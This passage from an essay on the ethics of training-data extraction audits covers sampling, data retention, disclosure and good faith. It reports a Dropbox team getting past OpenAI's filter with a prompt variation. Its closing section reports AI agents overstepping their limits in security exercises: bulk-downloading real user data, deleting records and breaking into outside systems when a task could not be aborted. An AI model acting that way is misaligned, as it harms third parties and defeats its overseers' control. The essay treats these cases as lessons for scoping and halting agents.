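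The methods used are a weak criterion for telling an audit from exploitation, because a test that uses only polite requests will miss what a determined attacker could extract. A good audit and a good attack may therefore consist of the same prompts.

### Whose text, and how much of it

For the 2020 study *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, the researchers chose GPT-2, which anyone could download and which OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They took whatever training text came out instead of looking for particular people, because they didn't want to build a tool for targeting individuals.

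Both choices reduced the potential harm without removing it. One person had put a name, phone number and address online as the contact for a software project. The researchers point out that these details were not secret, but that the model reproduced them outside that context. Random sampling also can't avoid people who would be in danger if their address came out. A targeted test for a volunteer's own data may do less harm than an untargeted one.

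Under *The Menlo Report*'s principle of justice, researchers should not pick people arbitrarily by traits such as health, or because they are convenient to study. A tester who uses the Huntington's forum only because diagnoses are easy to spot in the output would break this rule. Some health data is relevant to testing whether chatbots reveal diagnoses, but the tester should still explain why it has to come from these patients.

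The right quantity depends on the question. A single example can show that a leak exists, but estimating how common it is takes a sample. Of the 15,000 ChatGPT outputs that Nasr and colleagues examined, 16.9 per cent contained memorised personal information. If the outputs were independent, the sample-size formula from *Concord v. Anthropic* gives these figures at 95 per cent confidence:

| Outputs examined | Margin of error, in percentage points | Outputs with memorised personal information |
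|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | About 100 |
| 5,400 | 1 | About 910 |
| 15,000 | 0.6 | About 2,500 |

An estimate of 17 per cent, give or take 3 points, would probably have been enough to decide whether the leak was serious. The larger sample narrowed the margin of error by 2.4 points but exposed about 25 times as many outputs with personal information. Software did much of the searching, though, so nobody had to read all of them.

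A limit on the number of queries is hard to set in advance, because the tester doesn't yet know how often the model leaks data. If only one reply in 100,000 contains a leak, the tester needs about 300,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. That is far more queries than the ChatGPT test used, but it would expose only a few people, so the limit should be on exposures rather than queries.

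### What the tester keeps

According to *The Menlo Report*, records that identify people pose a risk for as long as they exist. Researchers should protect them throughout and destroy them once the work is over and others have had a reasonable time to check the results.

The tester can often save a similarity score instead of the text. The tester can also store a hash, a short code computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, so the tester can recognise a repeat without keeping the text itself.

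Hashes protect long passages better than short ones. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tries a billion a second can hash them all in ten seconds and find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Hashes can also only match exact copies, since changing one comma gives a completely different code, so the tester has to compute the similarity score before discarding the text.

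The drawback of deletion is that others can't inspect the evidence. A reader can repeat the prompts, but the provider may have changed or withdrawn the system. Deletion can also be improper if a lawsuit is likely, because the other side may be entitled to the records, including those of failed attempts. In such cases an independent body could hold a sealed copy, so that the tester has no private store of addresses and a court can still check the result.

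### Telling the provider, and then everyone else

All three of the best-known extraction studies informed the provider, but they published different amounts of what they had extracted:

| Study | What it tested | Whom the researchers told | Extracted text they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* | GPT-2 | OpenAI, and the person whose details appear in the main example | Examples with personal details partly masked |
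| Nasr and colleagues | ChatGPT and open models | OpenAI, 90 days before publication, and the developers of the other models | The 100 longest examples from ChatGPT, among others |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 13 books on four production systems | All four providers, 90 days before publication | Full comparisons for two books out of copyright |

The researchers who extracted training data from GPT-2 contacted the person in their main example in advance and got permission to use it. That is a good standard for a published example, but it is hard to apply to thousands of outputs.

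Nasr and colleagues noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 and reported it on 30 August. Ahmed and colleagues found in August 2025 that their method worked and told the providers on 9 September, before finishing their experiments. Three of the four providers acknowledged the report. When the 90-day disclosure period ended, the method still worked on some of the systems, and the researchers published anyway.

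Publishing before the provider had fixed the problem was probably right, because if researchers had to wait for a fix, a provider could prevent publication by doing nothing. The extra danger to the books' authors was also small, since extracting a whole book often cost more than $100 and a pirated copy is much easier to find. Publishing a working method for getting people's home addresses would be harder to defend.

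OpenAI treated the 2023 finding as both a flaw and misconduct. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how OpenAI had begun filtering the type of prompt behind it by the time the study came out in November. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported soon afterwards that ChatGPT now flagged such a request as a violation of its terms. But *ChatGPT will take serious offense* (Chakravarti, 2023) noted that OpenAI's written rules, last updated in March, did not specifically ban such requests. A user relying on those rules could hardly have known that OpenAI would object.

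Breitenbach and Wood worked for Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products. They found that the filter missed a variation of the prompt, and told OpenAI on 24 January 2024. OpenAI asked them to wait 90 days before publishing, confirmed that the problem was training-data extraction, and was blocking the variation by 29 January. It allowed Dropbox to publish in March, before the 90 days ended. OpenAI cooperated only after the tests, so a rule based only on prior consent would not take its cooperation into account.

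A report to the provider should contain what the provider needs to repeat the test, such as the prompts and settings. Sending these is usually better than sending the personal data itself, because the provider can run the prompts itself.

Including evidence that the output is real also helps. In *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a security researcher describes reporting to OpenAI that ChatGPT had leaked data between users. The researcher says that the reports were reopened, validated and rewarded with $2,000, and that part of the difficulty was telling a breach from a hallucination (invented output). That leak didn't involve memorised training data, but a memorisation report can meet the same doubt. A comparison with matched controls would help answer it.

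### Do published methods help attackers?

The GPT-2 researchers admitted that others could use their published attack to recover personal information, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. *The Menlo Report* adds that the balance depends on timing, because attackers may exploit a newly published weakness before defenders can repair it.

The ChatGPT case offers some support for publication. Other people had independently discovered the trick by early August 2023, before Nasr and colleagues reported it, although they didn't realise that the strange output was training data. Withholding the paper would therefore not have kept the prompt secret. Dropbox had also been studying a related weakness since April, and its later work exposed a gap in OpenAI's filter. This evidence doesn't show how many attackers learned the method from the paper, which would be hard to measure.

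A 90-day wait also helps only if the provider can do something during it. OpenAI could filter prompts on its own servers, but the developer of a downloadable model can't change the copies people already have. For those models, omitting the private text and the prompts that lead to a particular person is more useful than delaying the whole paper.

### Judging good faith afterwards

Most disputes about good faith arise after a test, when the tester can no longer change anything. A provider may then judge the tester by an embarrassing result, and a tester who set out to collect addresses may call it research once somebody notices.

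*The Menlo Report* suggests asking what a reasonable researcher would have done, with the knowledge, skill and care that the research community expects. The law judges negligence in much the same way, so judging a test afterwards isn't unfair in itself. But those expectations change, and a test should be judged by the ones that applied when it was run. In 2020, the GPT-2 researchers typed extracted strings into Google to check them. Today, a tester with access to a large offline collection of web text would have less excuse for sending a stranger's phone number to a search engine.

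The tester can reduce the uncertainty by leaving a dated plan with a university or a lawyer before the test begins. The plan shows what the tester meant to look for and when the test was supposed to stop. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before engaging in it. That works when the organisation will answer honestly, but a provider facing a copyright suit may just say no, in which case an independent reviewer is a better person to ask.

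A plan mainly makes departures from it visible. If the plan allowed 600 replies and the tester saved 60,000, the tester needs to explain the difference. A dishonest tester can also write a plan, so having one doesn't prove good faith.

### A least-intrusive test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot recites posts by patients. The test can start with text that exposes nobody and move on to sensitive text only if necessary:

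1. Write down the question, the model, the prompts, the maximum number of attempts and the result that will end the test.
2. Try the method on a planted canary if the provider cooperates, and otherwise on a public-domain book such as *Frankenstein*.
3. Move on to posts whose authors have volunteered them, and use volunteers' newer posts as matched controls.
4. Have software score each reply and store the score and a keyed hash, without displaying or saving the text.
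5. Stop once the results answer the question. If one old post stands out clearly from enough controls, the tester has good evidence of a leak and doesn't need to try everybody else's.
6. Send the provider the prompts and settings, and delete any remaining text when nobody needs it to check the result.

Testing with *Frankenstein* checks that the tester's method works, but it gives little evidence about the forum, because the book appears on many websites and a patient's post may appear on only one. Volunteers may also differ from other patients, so even if the model reproduces none of their posts, it might still reproduce other people's.

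A tester looking for unexpected leaks has no reference copy to compare against, because they have to collect output without knowing what it will contain. Software can search that output for patterns such as phone numbers, but someone may have to check a few of the results. One trained person can do this on an isolated computer, without sending screenshots to the rest of the team.

### From planted text to a rival's chatbot

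A provider that plants canaries in its own training data comes closest to a harmless test, because it owns the system, invented the text and can keep every reply. It can still make mistakes, such as using a random ten-digit phone number that belongs to somebody. An American provider would do better to use the numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199, which are reserved for fiction.

Testing one's own record is nearly as easy to justify. Marsh Heron could enter the first sentence of her post and see how the model continues it. Pasting in the whole post would give the provider another copy, which it might use for training. Before anyone runs a larger test on her behalf, they should check that she wrote the post, because a suspicious employer could pretend to be her. She could prove it by posting an agreed code from her forum account.

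Her consent doesn't cover her relatives. Huntington's disease is inherited, so her result reveals that one of her parents very probably carried the gene. *The Menlo Report* notes that one person's consent doesn't imply consent from other members of a group. She can still check her own post, but the lack of her relatives' consent is a reason not to publish the text in a paper.

Asking a chatbot for a named stranger's phone number is much harder to defend, even though the tester takes only one number. A volunteer's number would usually answer the same research question. The request is easier to defend if the stranger has asked for help, for example because an abusive former partner is looking for her, or if a regulator is investigating her complaint. A wrong answer can also cause harm, since the number may belong to someone else. Quantity can't settle the matter alone, because one number in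 the hands of a stalker can do more damage than a thousand that software has counted and discarded.

Bulk sampling like that of Nasr and colleagues is defensible when the tester wants to measure how much a system leaks and can't do so with invented data. The researchers didn't single anyone out, they told OpenAI, and their finding was useful to millions of users. Such a test becomes harder to defend with every reply that the tester reads or keeps unnecessarily. Selling the same 15,000 outputs to a marketing company would be exploitation, although the provider's logs would look identical.

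Several of those researchers worked for Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI. A competitor has a commercial reason to make a rival look bad and may be tempted to test only that rival. The researchers partly addressed this concern by trying the attack on other production systems, where they say it didn't work, and by testing nine open models in a different way. They also gave OpenAI time to respond.

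A competitor that wants to copy a rival's model has to keep that model's replies to train its own. A company auditing a rival's model for memorised text can discard most replies after scoring them, or let a university run the test. If the auditing company refuses to do either, the rival has good reason to be suspicious.

### An AI agent that exceeds its scope

Suppose a university asks an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use the internet by itself, to measure how much of the Huntington's forum a chatbot has memorised. The agent needs reference copies of the posts, finds that the forum's database still has its default password and uses it to download everything, including private messages. The university has a good purpose and the provider's consent to query the chatbot, but nobody authorised the download.

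Claude models did something similar in the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, though these did not involve memorised text. In four security exercises, the models were prompted to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

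One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company in its reasoning. It still treated the company as part of the exercise, because it could reach it from the exercise network and its name matched the fictional target's. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

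This suggests that the university should list the systems its agent may use, as a penetration-testing contract would, and state that everything else is off limits. But written limits may not be enough. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent of the time. The university should therefore also block the agent from connecting to anything except the chatbot.

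The agent also needs a way to stop. In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a researcher who checks the results the next morning may be too late. A separate program could halt the agent as soon as it tries to reach an unlisted system or collects more text than the plan allows.

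If the agent gets the forum's data anyway, the university can't blame the software, because the university chose the agent, the task and the limits. It should tell the forum immediately, keep the data secure until the two agree how to delete it, and leave it out of the study.
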